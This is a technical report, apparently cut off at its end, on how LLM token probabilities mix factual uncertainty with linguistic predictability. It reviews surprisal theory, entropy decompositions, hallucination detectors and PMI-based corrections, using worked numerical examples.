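# Separating factual uncertainty from linguistic predictability in token probabilities

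## What a token probability mixes together

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a simple rule then picks one. The model produces these probabilities whenever it writes an answer, so anyone with access to them can get them with almost no extra computation.

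A token's probability depends on how predictable the wording is as well as on the facts, so it doesn't directly measure how far to trust the answer. Training teaches a model to predict the next token of ordinary text, which can be easy or hard for many reasons besides the facts in it. Grammar nearly forces some words, and habit favours certain phrases. Linguistic predictability here means how far wording, grammar and habit alone determine the next token. Because of it, a date generated with probability 0.95 is not necessarily safer to trust than one generated with probability 0.2. The following sections examine whether various methods can recover the part of these probabilities that concerns the facts, what computation, extra models and labelled data they need, and what new mistakes they introduce.

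### From one token to a whole sentence

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer. At step $t$ the model produces a next-token distribution, $p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The chain rule of probability turns these single predictions into the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

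If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.25, the answer has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.18. No factor exceeds 1, so long answers tend to have low probabilities even when every token is likely. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this length bias as one of the problems with using likelihood as a confidence score.

The output also depends on the rule that picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after temperature has sharpened or flattened the distribution or top-p has removed the least probable tokens. Two samples for the same question can therefore differ, and several later methods use these differences.

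Products of small numbers are awkward to handle, so most work uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability in its context:

$$s(y_t) = -\log_2 p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/4 has 2. Surprisals add when probabilities multiply, so the three tokens in the earlier example have a total surprisal of 0.15 + 0.32 + 2 = 2.47 bits. Perplexity, a common score for whole passages, is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token, which here is $2^{2.47/3} \approx 1.77$.

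Surprisal belongs to the token that came out. Token entropy belongs to the whole distribution at that step, and is the average surprisal over everything that could have come out:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log_2 p(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out.

### Three reasons for a low probability

Suppose a model is writing about an invented painter, Ingrid Dahl, and has just written "Dahl took her degree in". Five continuations share all the probability. The numbers are made up, and each word counts as one token, though real models often split words.

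| Next word | Probability | Surprisal | Compared with "painting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| painting | 0.25 | 2 bits | the word that comes out |
| art | 0.25 | 2 bits | looser wording for the same fact |
| sculpture | 0.125 | 3 bits | a rival field of study |
| 1931 | 0.25 | 2 bits | the year instead of the field |
| Norway | 0.125 | 3 bits | the place instead of the field |

Of the four alternatives to "painting", only "sculpture" contradicts it. The probability of "painting" is still only 0.25, which looks like serious doubt, where "doubt" means that probability is spread over several options.

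This example follows Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), who distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*. They assess uncertainty for each claim, a short statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself. Claim-value uncertainty is doubt about which piece of information is right, such as painting or sculpture, or 1931 or 1932. Surface-form uncertainty is doubt about which of several equivalent wordings to use. Claim-order uncertainty is doubt about which kind of fact to state next, such as a field of study, a year or a place. They argue that only claim-value uncertainty bears on whether the text is true, and that the other two are noise for a fact-checker.

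The entropy of the Dahl distribution is 2.25 bits, the sum of contributions from three choices. The choice between a field (0.625), a year (0.25) and a place (0.125) contributes 1.30 bits. The choice between painting and sculpture, which arises only if a field comes next, contributes 0.45 bits. This is the doubt about the fact, and it makes up a fifth of the total. The choice between the words "painting" and "art" contributes the remaining 0.50 bits.

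The breakdown requires someone to decide that "art" and "painting" state the same fact, which is arguable, since a degree in painting is a degree in art but the reverse may not hold. In practice, this decision is usually left to a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two texts and classifies whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The model should label the sentence a contradiction if "sculpture" replaces "painting", and neutral if "1931" does. Fadeeva and colleagues used these labels to build claim-conditioned probability (CCP), a score for single words that a later section covers.

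Some evidence suggests that the wording part is noise. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording varied among sampled answers with the same meaning, using question-answering tests and open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. This variation correlated only weakly with correctness.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe the effect of claim order in biographies. When a model regenerates a sentence from the text before it, it may describe the person's family instead of their profession. They attribute this to uncertainty about the order of the facts rather than about the facts themselves. That explanation is sensible but perhaps incomplete. A model might also put probability on the year because its training data never settled the field of study,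 in which case the choice of topic would partly reflect factual doubt.

An older distinction separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information could remove it. For example, Dahl's diploma would show whether Dahl studied painting or sculpture. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with full knowledge, as when a biographer could write either "art" or "painting" and no archive could settle which is right. These two types only loosely match the kinds of uncertainty above, because a request to name one of Dahl's pupils may have ten right answers, and then even uncertainty about the value is aleatoric. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* points out that neither an answer's likelihood nor its token entropy can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The usual Bayesian remedy, which compares several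 versions of a model, is described later.

### False names with a high probability

In the Dahl example, a possibly true statement looked doubtful. The opposite error, where a false statement looks reliable, is more dangerous. "Hallucination" usually means generated content that is false or unsupported, but here it mainly means factual error. Some hallucinations have high probability because the false name fits a familiar pattern.

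Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, which averaged 0.765 on wrong answers. Between 40 and 70 percent of the wrong answers named a person or city better known than the correct one. Between 20 and 40 percent named something that appears with the subject of the question in more Wikipedia articles than the correct answer does. A typical error is naming a film's producer instead of its director.

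Fame alone does not explain the pattern, because when ChatGPT named the wrong director, the median wrong name had Wikipedia pages in 5 languages, against 21 for the right one. The link between a particular question and a particular answer also seems to matter. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) varied that link directly in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They trained small models on invented biographies and controlled how often a surname predicted attributes such as the city of birth. As the association grew stronger, detectors based on perplexity and entropy became much worse at spotting false answers.

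A confident error doesn't always mean that the model lacks the knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled one of them out. Many of the wrong choices came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts in isolation.

Errors of this kind need a different name from errors that change on every attempt. Farquhar and colleagues use the word confabulation only for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), for example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for the same man in three attempts: 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. By contrast, a model may well name the same popular but wrong director every time. Farquhar and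 colleagues exclude such consistent errors from their definition and don't claim that their method catches them. Any method that relies on variation between answers has the same limitation, because these errors don't vary.

### An early split of the entropy

The idea that token entropy has a factual part is older than ChatGPT. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, studied systems that describe an image or a table, where the input settles what is true. They sorted the vocabulary at each step into tokens that would state something false in that context, the set $\mathcal{V}_h$, and all the others. The entropy then falls into two sums:

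$$H = -\sum_{v \notin \mathcal{V}_h} p(v)\log p(v) \; - \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}_h} p(v)\log p(v).$$

The first sum is uncertainty among suitable tokens, and the second comes from probability on unsuitable ones. If Dahl studied painting in Norway until 1931, the second sum includes only "sculpture", which contributes 0.375 of the 2.25 bits. This method splits uncertainty by truth, whereas Fadeeva and colleagues sort alternatives by the kind of choice they represent, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

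Even the undivided entropy was associated with errors in these tasks. Xiao and Wang checked by hand whether the verbs in 400 captions from each of four image-captioning models suited the pictures. Depending on the model, 0 to 3 percent of verbs generated at an entropy below 0.8 were wrong, compared with 22 to 44 percent of those above 4.0. For sentences generated from Wikipedia tables, they compared the 5 percent with the lowest average uncertainty and the 5 percent with the highest. Annotators judged 99.0 percent of the low-uncertainty sentences faithful to the table, and 41.3 percent of the high-uncertainty ones.

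The data support the relationship more strongly than the mathematics does. Xiao and Wang note that the formula doesn't imply a monotonic relationship. A near-zero chance of hallucination requires a near-zero second sum, but the second sum can also be near zero when hallucination is likely. Suppose, as in the popular director example, that a false name has probability 0.98 and the true one 0.02. The second sum is then about 0.03 bits and the total entropy about 0.14 bits, both close to zero, while the chance of sampling the false name is 98 percent.

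The second sum is also hard to compute in practice, because one must already know which tokens would be false, and that is what a detector is supposed to find out. Xiao and Wang used lists of object names for the captions and human judgement for the verbs, but there is no such list for an open-ended biography.

### How to score a detector

Most of the methods in later sections give each claim or answer a score that is higher when an error seems more likely. Two summaries of how well such scores work recur throughout the report. Suppose a detector scores five claims, giving the two false ones 0.9 and 0.4, and the three true ones 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1.

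ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. The detector orders four of the six possible pairs correctly, so its ROC-AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) shows that the share of false claims in the test set does not affect ROC-AUC.

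PR-AUC does depend on the share of claims that are false. Precision is the fraction of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the fraction of false claims that the detector flags. PR-AUC averages precision as recall rises. In the example, catching the first false claim takes one flag, with precision 1, and catching both takes four, with precision 0.5, so the average is 0.75. A detector that guesses scores the share of false claims, here 0.4, so a PR-AUC is hard to interpret without knowing that share. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC can also give very different impressions of the same detector. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validation in image analysis, includes a simulated case with rare positives in which ROC-AUC is 0.95 and average precision, which is PR-AUC as defined here, is 0.32.

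Raw token probabilities do poorly by these measures at detecting unsupported claims in biographies. Fadeeva and colleagues had four models write about 100 famous people in English and checked each claim automatically against Wikipedia. One minus the product of a claim's word probabilities reached a ROC-AUC between 0.54 and 0.64, depending on the model. Perplexity reached 0.53 to 0.61, and the highest token entropy in the claim reached 0.53 to 0.63. For Mistral 7b, where 28.9 percent of the claims lacked support, the probability score had a PR-AUC of 0.26, which is no better than guessing. Sentence-length answers to single questions are an easier case because they leave less doubt about what to say next. For such answers, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average ROC-AUC of 0.691 using plain entropy over sampled answers, without grouping them by meaning.

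## Surprisal theory and why function words differ from content words

Psycholinguists used surprisal to explain reading long before anyone used token probabilities to check facts. They found that readers spend longer on words that are improbable in context. To explain this, they had to ask what makes a word probable, which depends on whether it is a function word or a content word. Function words, such as "the", "of" and "would", come from a small closed class and mainly carry grammar. Content words are nouns, main verbs, adjectives, numbers and names, and they carry most of a sentence's information.

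### From ruled-out analyses to reading effort

*A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) proposed surprisal theory. In the theory, a reader keeps every grammatical analysis of a sentence in mind, each with its own probability. Every new word rules out some of these analyses, and the more probability they held, the more effort the word takes to read. The word's surprisal is the logarithm of the ratio of the total probability before the word to the total after it.

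Hale's main example is "the horse raced past the barn fell", a grammatical sentence that most people misread. They take "raced" as the main verb and stumble at "fell", which fits only if someone raced the horse past the barn. Using a toy grammar, Hale computed a surprisal of 5.9 bits for "fell" and at most 1 bit for every other word. "The" had a surprisal of 0 bits both times, because the grammar allows no other word there. "Horse" and "barn" had 1 bit each, because the grammar contains two equally likely nouns.

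Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, which the journal *Cognition* published in 2008, reached the same formula by another route. Levy assumed that a reader holds a probability distribution $P_k$ over all complete interpretations $T$ of the sentence after $k$ words, and that effort is the size of the change when the next word arrives. The usual measure of such a change is relative entropy, and here it equals surprisal exactly:

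$$D(P_{k+1}\,\|\,P_k)=\sum_T P_{k+1}(T)\,\log_2\frac{P_{k+1}(T)}{P_k(T)}=-\log_2 P(w_{k+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_k).$$

This follows because a new word rules out the interpretations that don't fit it and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by the same factor, one over the word's probability. Every ratio in the sum is therefore the same. If the remaining interpretations held a quarter of the probability, each becomes four times as probable, and the size of the update is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

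Grammar, topic and general knowledge all shape what a reader expects, but in surprisal theory they affect reading effort only through the probability of the word. Levy calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck" for this reason. Two models that give the same word probabilities make the same predictions about reading, whatever produced those probabilities. This is convenient for a theory of reading, which doesn't have to specify how the mind represents grammar. But a fact-checker needs to know whether a word was improbable because of the grammar or because of a gap in knowledge, and the probability alone doesn't show which.

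### Is the link a straight line?

How exactly effort rises with surprisal has been disputed for over a decade. If readers simply guessed the next word and lost a fixed amount of time when they were wrong, the average delay for a word with probability $p$ would be proportional to $1-p$. A fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 would then make almost no difference. Surprisal theory in its usual form predicts that this fall adds as much effort as a fall from 1 to 0.01, since both add 6.6 bits of surprisal.

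Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, combined two large sets of reading times with a statistical language model. They found that reading time followed the logarithm of a word's probability, from nearly certain words down to one-in-a-million words. To explain this, they proposed that people process words in fragments, so a listener starts on "candy" before the speaker has finished saying it. The probabilities of the fragments multiply, while their processing times add up, as surprisals do.

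In a controlled experiment, Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) instead found that reading slowdowns were linear in word probability. They wrote 216 sets of three sentences in which the same word was highly, moderately or barely predictable. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026), which reanalysed these data, gives an example in which people asked to continue "she has to wear" would readily say "glasses" after a remark about terrible eyesight, but rarely after one about a stubborn mother. On average, people guessed the target word about 91, 20 and 1 percent of the time in the three conditions. The first drop is nearly four times as large as the second in probability but only half as large in bits, so the linear account predicts a larger slowdown for the first drop, while the logarithmic account predicts a larger one for the second.

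Later evidence mostly favours a logarithmic effect. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, analysed over 2.2 million data points from six English datasets, using a statistical method that could fit almost any curve. Reading times kept rising roughly in a straight line with surprisal even when a word's probability fell below about 2 percent, where an effect linear in probability would have left them almost unchanged. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, extended the test to five language families. Each extra bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 milliseconds to the time readers spent on a word at first pass, and flexible curves predicted reading times no better than straight lines did. A few other studies have reported an effect steeper than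 logarithmic. FORRT's replication record, *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, lists one attempt to repeat the 2021 experiment, by Buggy and colleagues (2026), who tracked eye movements and found a logarithmic effect.

The dispute matters somewhat for token probabilities. If processing effort is proportional to the negative logarithm of a word's probability, the effort from separate choices adds up, so it makes sense to ask how much of a word's difficulty comes from grammar and how much from the choice of word.

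### Uncertainty before the word arrives

A word's surprisal can affect a reader only once the word is visible. *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (2022) calls reading that reacts to the visible word responsive, and contrasts it with anticipatory reading, where people decide in advance how much time to give the next word based on how hard they expect it to be. The natural measure of this expected difficulty is the next word's entropy, which psycholinguists call contextual entropy. Wilcox and colleagues approximated it with token entropy.

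Using a multilingual model, Wilcox and colleagues found that adding entropy to surprisal improved their predictions of reading times in 8 of the 11 languages, though the gain was statistically significant in only 5. Replacing surprisal with entropy tended to make the predictions worse. Readers seem to respond mainly to the word they see and slightly to the uncertainty before it.

Entropy and surprisal can also interact. In the eye-tracking data of *Prediction as a basis for skilled reading*, surprising words lengthened the first fixation most when entropy was low, meaning that the context strongly predicted another word. On later measures, such as total reading time, the two effects were additive. A model that uses greedy decoding can't produce a high-surprisal token from a low-entropy distribution, because it always picks the most probable token, which has most of the probability. A model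 that samples can produce one, and a detector using entropy alone would miss that the token was improbable.

### Small classes and open classes

Function words are usually easier to predict than content words, for several reasons. There are few of them, because English almost never gains a new preposition, though it gains new names every day. They are also very frequent, so even a small model is trained on each one in a huge number of contexts. Grammar often allows only one or two of them in a given position. After "the capital", for example, "of" is easy to predict without knowing any geography.

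Names and numbers have many grammatical alternatives. If a model had no information about a person's birth year except that it fell in the twentieth century, and spread its probability evenly over the hundred possible years, each year would have a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Every year would be equally grammatical, so only knowledge about the person can narrow the options. The probability of a year can therefore reveal a lack of knowledge, which the probability of "of" rarely does.

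Hale's calculations showed this contrast between function words and content words. With a grammar taken from a sample of *Wall Street Journal* text, which had a far larger vocabulary than the earlier toy grammar, "the" had a surprisal of about 3 bits in the test sentence, while "banker" and "buy-back" had about 12 each. The rule has exceptions, however. The preposition "about" in the same sentence had a surprisal of 8.6 bits, and a function word can be surprising when the whole construction is unusual.

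Function words can also change the facts a sentence states. "Not" reverses a claim, and "before" and "after" put two events in opposite orders. The stop-word filters in the next section drop function words, including these, from a confidence score.

### One bit for the category, two for the word

Suppose a biography of one of Ingrid Dahl's pupils has reached the words "was born in". The model puts probability 0.5 on some year and the other 0.5 on places. Given that a year comes next, 1958 has probability 0.25. The probability of "1958" is then 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and its surprisal is 3 bits. One of those bits comes from the choice of a year over a place, and the other two come from the choice of 1958 over other years. In general, if a word $w$ belongs to one category $c$,

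$$-\log_2 P(w\mid \text{context}) = -\log_2 P(c\mid \text{context})\;-\;\log_2 P(w\mid c,\text{context}).$$

Smith and Levy use the same identity to explain why "who" takes longer to read in "a performer bowed who had really impressed the audience" than in "a performer who had really impressed the audience bowed". Once a relative clause has begun, "who" is presumably about as likely in either sentence. The difference is in how likely a relative clause is at that point, which is the category part of the identity. When people were asked to continue these sentences, nobody produced "who" in either position, so counting their guesses would have shown no difference.

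Roark, Bachrach and colleagues (2009), in *Deriving lexical and syntactic expectation-based measures for psycholinguistic modeling*, split surprisal into syntactic and lexical parts using a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure word by word. Their parser adds all the structure a word needs, down to its part of speech, before it adds the word itself. The probability lost in building the structure gives syntactic surprisal, and the probability lost in adding the word gives lexical surprisal. The two add up to the word's total surprisal. When a word fits several structures, as "raced" does because it can be a past tense or a participle, the parser sums over all of them.

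Roark and colleagues tested the measures on 23 people who read four stories one word at a time. Syntactic surprisal predicted reading times for content words, but lexical surprisal did not. The reverse was true for function words. This is surprising because there are many more content words to choose from, so lexical surprisal should matter more for them. They suspect the cause was the parser's fairly small set of training texts, which didn't supply the world knowledge needed to predict a particular noun. Function words depend less on that knowledge and are frequent enough for their probabilities to be estimated well. If this explanation is right, the lexical surprisal values for content words were mostly noise.

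Although modern language models encode far more knowledge, the word part of their surprisal is still not a reliable measure of factual doubt, as the Dahl example shows. "Painting" had a probability of 0.25 after "Dahl took her degree in". The alternatives were common nouns ("art", "sculpture"), a year and a country. Its 2 bits of surprisal break down as follows.

| Choice | Probability | Surprisal |
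|---|---|---|
| a common noun instead of a year or country | 0.625 | 0.68 bits |
| "painting" or "art" instead of "sculpture" | 0.8 | 0.32 bits |
| "painting" instead of "art" | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| all choices together | 0.25 | 2 bits |

Grammar accounts for only the first row. Of the 1.32 bits in the word part, 1 bit is uncertainty about surface form and the other 0.32 bits are uncertainty about what Dahl studied.

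Grammatical categories are also too coarse for this purpose. "Born in Oslo" and "born in Norway" both use a proper noun and can both be true, so the choice between them adds to the word part even when the model is certain of the birthplace. Factual uncertainty can also be counted in the category part, if a model that doesn't know the birth year shifts its probability to places.

### Larger models find names too easy

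Language models that predicted text better used to predict reading times better too. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found that this relationship had reversed. They took 17 models from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, and computed the surprisal of every word in two collections of English text: ten stories that 181 people had read word by word, and 67 newspaper editorials with eye-tracking data from 10 readers. For each model they fitted a regression that predicted reading times from surprisal and simple properties such as word length, and measured how much surprisal improved the fit.

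In every family, the smallest model fit human reading times best. Among the GPT-Neo and OPT models, each increase in size improved next-word prediction but worsened the fit to reading times. To find out why, Oh and Schuler looked for the kinds of words whose reading times the larger models predicted worst. Names were among the worst for all three families and both collections. The larger models gave names such low surprisal that the regressions predicted shorter reading times than people needed. Other nouns and adjectives showed the same pattern, and the surprisal of these content words typically differed by more than 2 bits between the smallest and largest models of a family.

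Their example is "Elvis Presley". After "Elvis", a large model predicts "Presley" almost with certainty, so the surname has almost no surprisal. But people take longer to read a famous name than a plain phrase like "a singer", apparently because the name calls up many associations.

Predicted reading times for function words had the opposite error. They were too long, notably for modal verbs such as "would" in the stories and for conjunctions in the editorials. The error comes from the regression rather than from higher surprisal on function words in larger models, since surprisal on modals differed by less than 1 bit between the smallest and largest models. Suppose readers need 24 extra milliseconds for a name and 12 for a modal. If a small model gives them 8 and 4 bits of surprisal, a rate of 3 milliseconds per bit fits both exactly. If a large model gives both words 4 bits, the best fit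 is 4.5 milliseconds per bit, which predicts 18 milliseconds for each word, too little for the name and too much for the modal.

*Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024), a follow-up, points to word frequency as the cause. It added a fourth family of models and two more text collections, and found that the effect of size was strongest for the rarest words. During training, models of all sizes learned to predict frequent words early and about equally well. They learned rare words later, and larger models learned them better. Early training brought surprisal closer to human reading times, but further training moved it away again. Larger models drew on more distant context and on stronger links between neighbouring words, which the paper calls "superhumanly complex associations".

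Training on the test texts, many of which are available online, does not fully explain why larger models fit reading times worse. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched two large training sets for passages from five reading-time collections. Some passages from one collection appeared in full, mostly fewer than ten times each, but the overlaps were otherwise short. They then trained three new models on about 21 billion tokens that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any test passage. The larger models still fitted reading times worse on all five collections, and training the models directly on the test texts exaggerated this effect. The new models had at most 162 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't settle how much of a very large model's advantage comes from verbatim memory.

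Model size changes the surprisal of names much more than that of function words, which matters for fact-checking. A threshold tuned on one model may not suit a larger one, and an average over all tokens can hide the change in names because the surprisal of function words barely changes.

### How fine are people's expectations?

The traditional way to measure predictability is a cloze test, in which people read the start of a sentence and guess the next word. With 40 participants, the lowest nonzero score is 2.5 percent, and any word that no one guesses scores zero. Methods that sample a handful of answers from a language model are coarse in the same way.

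Nair and Oh compared cloze results with surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 model, and GPT-2 predicted reading times better on four of six measures. They then restricted GPT-2 separately in three ways. They estimated its probabilities from only as many sampled words as there had been human guesses, grouped similar words in its vocabulary so that "couch" and "sofa" could share one probability, and stopped it from predicting rare words. Each restriction made its reading-time predictions significantly worse, and with the human number of samples GPT-2 no longer beat the cloze test.

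The clustering result suggests that one measure may not serve both purposes. A fact-checker wants to ignore the difference between "couch" and "sofa", but ignoring such differences made reading times harder to predict. The clusters were crude, though, and Nair and Oh leave open whether readers really have such fine expectations or whether GPT-2's probabilities fit reading times for some other reason.

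### Credit for near-synonyms

A gentler approach keeps the words separate but gives each one partial credit for similar alternatives. Giulianelli and colleagues (2023) proposed information value, which measures how different a word or longer continuation is, on average, from what could have come instead. For single words, let $d(w,w')$ be a distance between 0 (equivalent) and 1 (unrelated). Information value is then

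$$i(w)=\sum_{w'} d(w,w')\,p(w'\mid \text{context}).$$

Meister, Giulianelli and Pimentel (2024), in *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory*, connected this to ordinary surprisal with a formula from ecology, where researchers measure the diversity of a habitat and want two closely related species to count for less than two unrelated ones. With similarity $z(w,w') = 1-d(w,w')$, they define similarity-adjusted surprisal as

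$$h_z(w)=-\log_2\sum_{w'} z(w,w')\,p(w'\mid \text{context}).$$

If every word is similar only to itself, this measure equals ordinary surprisal. Otherwise, it adds the probabilities of similar words to the word's own, weighted by similarity. The sum inside the logarithm equals $1-i(w)$, so this measure and $i(w)$ always rank words in the same order. In the Dahl example, treating "art" as fully similar to "painting" and the other alternatives as completely dissimilar lowers the surprisal of "painting" from 2 bits to 1, which removes the part due to the choice of wording.

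The evidence from reading is mixed. Meister and colleagues tested the measure on four collections and mostly computed similarity from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. Adding the version with context-free embeddings to ordinary surprisal improved predictions for Natural Stories and Dundee, the same stories and editorials that Oh and Schuler used. It made no significant difference on a third collection and made predictions worse on the fourth, which has the shortest passages. Nair and Oh later computed the measure from cloze guesses and from small samples of GPT-2's predictions, and both versions predicted reading times poorly.

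Fact-checking raises a more serious problem, because similar words can state incompatible facts. In the example of the pupil born in 1958, suppose the only other candidate years are 1956, 1957 and 1959, each as likely as 1958. If the similarity between any two of these years is 0.9 and places get no credit, the surprisal of "1958" falls from 3 bits to 1.11. One bit still comes from the choice of a year over a place, so the uncertainty about which year is right has fallen from 2 bits to 0.11, even though at most one of the four years can be correct. "Painting" and "sculpture" would also earn credit from each other. Semantic entropy avoids part of this problem by checking whether two answers entail each other instead of how similar they are.

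### Effort and truth

Surprisal theory needs a statement of how surprisal relates to something researchers can observe, such as reading time. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) calls this a linking hypothesis. Levy's derivation and the measured milliseconds per bit support such a link for reading. A detector of factual errors needs a link between surprisal and falsehood, which the theory doesn't provide. For example, someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will read that claim without effort and slow down at "Canberra".

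The texts also differ. In the reading studies, people wrote the sentences and the models only scored them. When larger models gave lower surprisal to a name, it was the name the writer had used, so their associations generally favored the right word. In a generated answer, the model scores a name that it produced itself, usually because the name was probable. The same kind of association can then make a false name just as unsurprising, as with the film directors in the previous section.

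## Subtracting and weighting predictable words

The simplest way to reduce the effect of ordinary wording is to take the surprisals a model already produces and correct them for predictability. One correction subtracts the surprisal a word would have without the relevant context. Others ignore predictable words or give them less weight. All of them take little compute compared with sampling many answers, though most need a second pass over the text or a small helper model.

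### With and without the context

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the number of bits by which the context $x$ lowers the surprisal of an answer $y$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}=-\log_2 p(y)-\bigl(-\log_2 p(y\mid x)\bigr).$$

PMI is zero when the context doesn't change a word's probability. The "of" in "the capital of", for example, has a PMI close to zero with almost any document.

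*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) uses PMI to answer multiple-choice questions. The title refers to the way different wordings of the same idea have to share the available probability. One of the paper's questions asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model puts far more probability on "Bathtub", an equally correct answer that isn't listed. Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has probability 0.002 after the question and 0.0001 without it, while the wrong option "Puddle" has 0.004 and 0.001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but the question makes "Whirlpool bath" 20 times as likely and "Puddle" only 4 times as likely. Their PMIs are therefore 4.3 and 2 bits, so choosing the option with the higher PMI gives the right answer.

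Dividing by $p(y)$ assumes that rare wording lowers an answer's probability by the same factor with and without the question. It is also hard to estimate $p(y)$, because language models give erratic probabilities to a phrase with nothing before it. Holtzman and colleagues therefore kept a short piece of the prompt, such as "because" or "the answer is:", and divided by the answer's probability after that piece. They call the result domain-conditional PMI.

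They tested PMI on 16 sets of questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. It had the best or tied for best accuracy on 62.5 to 87 percent of the sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy on a set of elementary science questions rose from 33.2 percent with raw probability to 58.0 percent with PMI. On another science set, ARC Easy, accuracy fell from 73.5 to 63.3 percent. Many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, so PMI removes a useful clue when it removes the effect of their familiarity.

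To check that competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each option. In one example, the model originally gave "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16 as the reason a bar closed, and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. After the reversal, the fixed sentence had a log probability of about −12 with either option. The accuracy figures are less convincing. Reversing the questions should have raised accuracy when options were scored by raw probability, but it did so for only four of the eight models and lowered accuracy for three.

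PMI has a more basic limitation for fact-checking, because it measures how much a word depends on the context, not whether the word is true. If a model already gives "Paris" a high probability as the capital of France, a document containing that fact barely raises it, so "Paris" gets a low PMI. When a model answers without a document, one could instead remove the subject's name, such as the title of a film whose director is in question. This would count against a famous director whether or not the answer is right. It would not catch a producer wrongly named as the director, because the film's title makes the producer's name likely.

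### Subtracting only when the model is uncertain

Summaries suit PMI better, since the source document settles which statements have support. In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) start from the hypothesis that a summariser falls back on common words when it is uncertain what comes next. Their method, conditional PMI, changes how the model chooses each token:

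$$\text{score}(y_t)=\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[H_t\ge\tau]\,\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t}).$$

The last probability comes from a language model that has not seen the document $x$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly this term is subtracted. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[H_t\ge\tau]$ is 1 when the token entropy $H_t$ is at least the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so the subtraction happens only at uncertain steps.

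The experiments used BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, 500 of which had human labels for unsupported passages. Entropy rose where such passages began. In one of two summarisers, it averaged 3.11 at the first unsupported token but 2.45 at later ones, close to the 2.39 average for supported tokens. Once a false name has begun, the rest of it is easy to predict, so an entropy-based detector can easily miss it.

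Conditional PMI lowered the scores of first unsupported tokens more than those of supported ones. The average drops were 0.55 and 0.35 in a model trained from scratch, and 0.13 and 0.07 in BART, a pretrained model. The effect on finished summaries is unclear. With conditional PMI, summaries scored slightly higher on a factuality classifier trained for this dataset but lower on one trained on other news. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the classifier trained for this dataset more, but the summaries had no human evaluation.

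In one of their examples, an article reports that a driver killed a man on a motorbike. With conditional PMI, the model trained from scratch wrote that the crash "killed a couple". The article uses the word "couple" where the driver admits to drinking "a couple of pints". The example doesn't prove that the subtraction caused the error, but PMI rewards any word that the source makes more likely, even if the model uses it in the wrong place. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) later applied the domain-conditional version to summaries.

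### Comparing entropies with and without a hospital record

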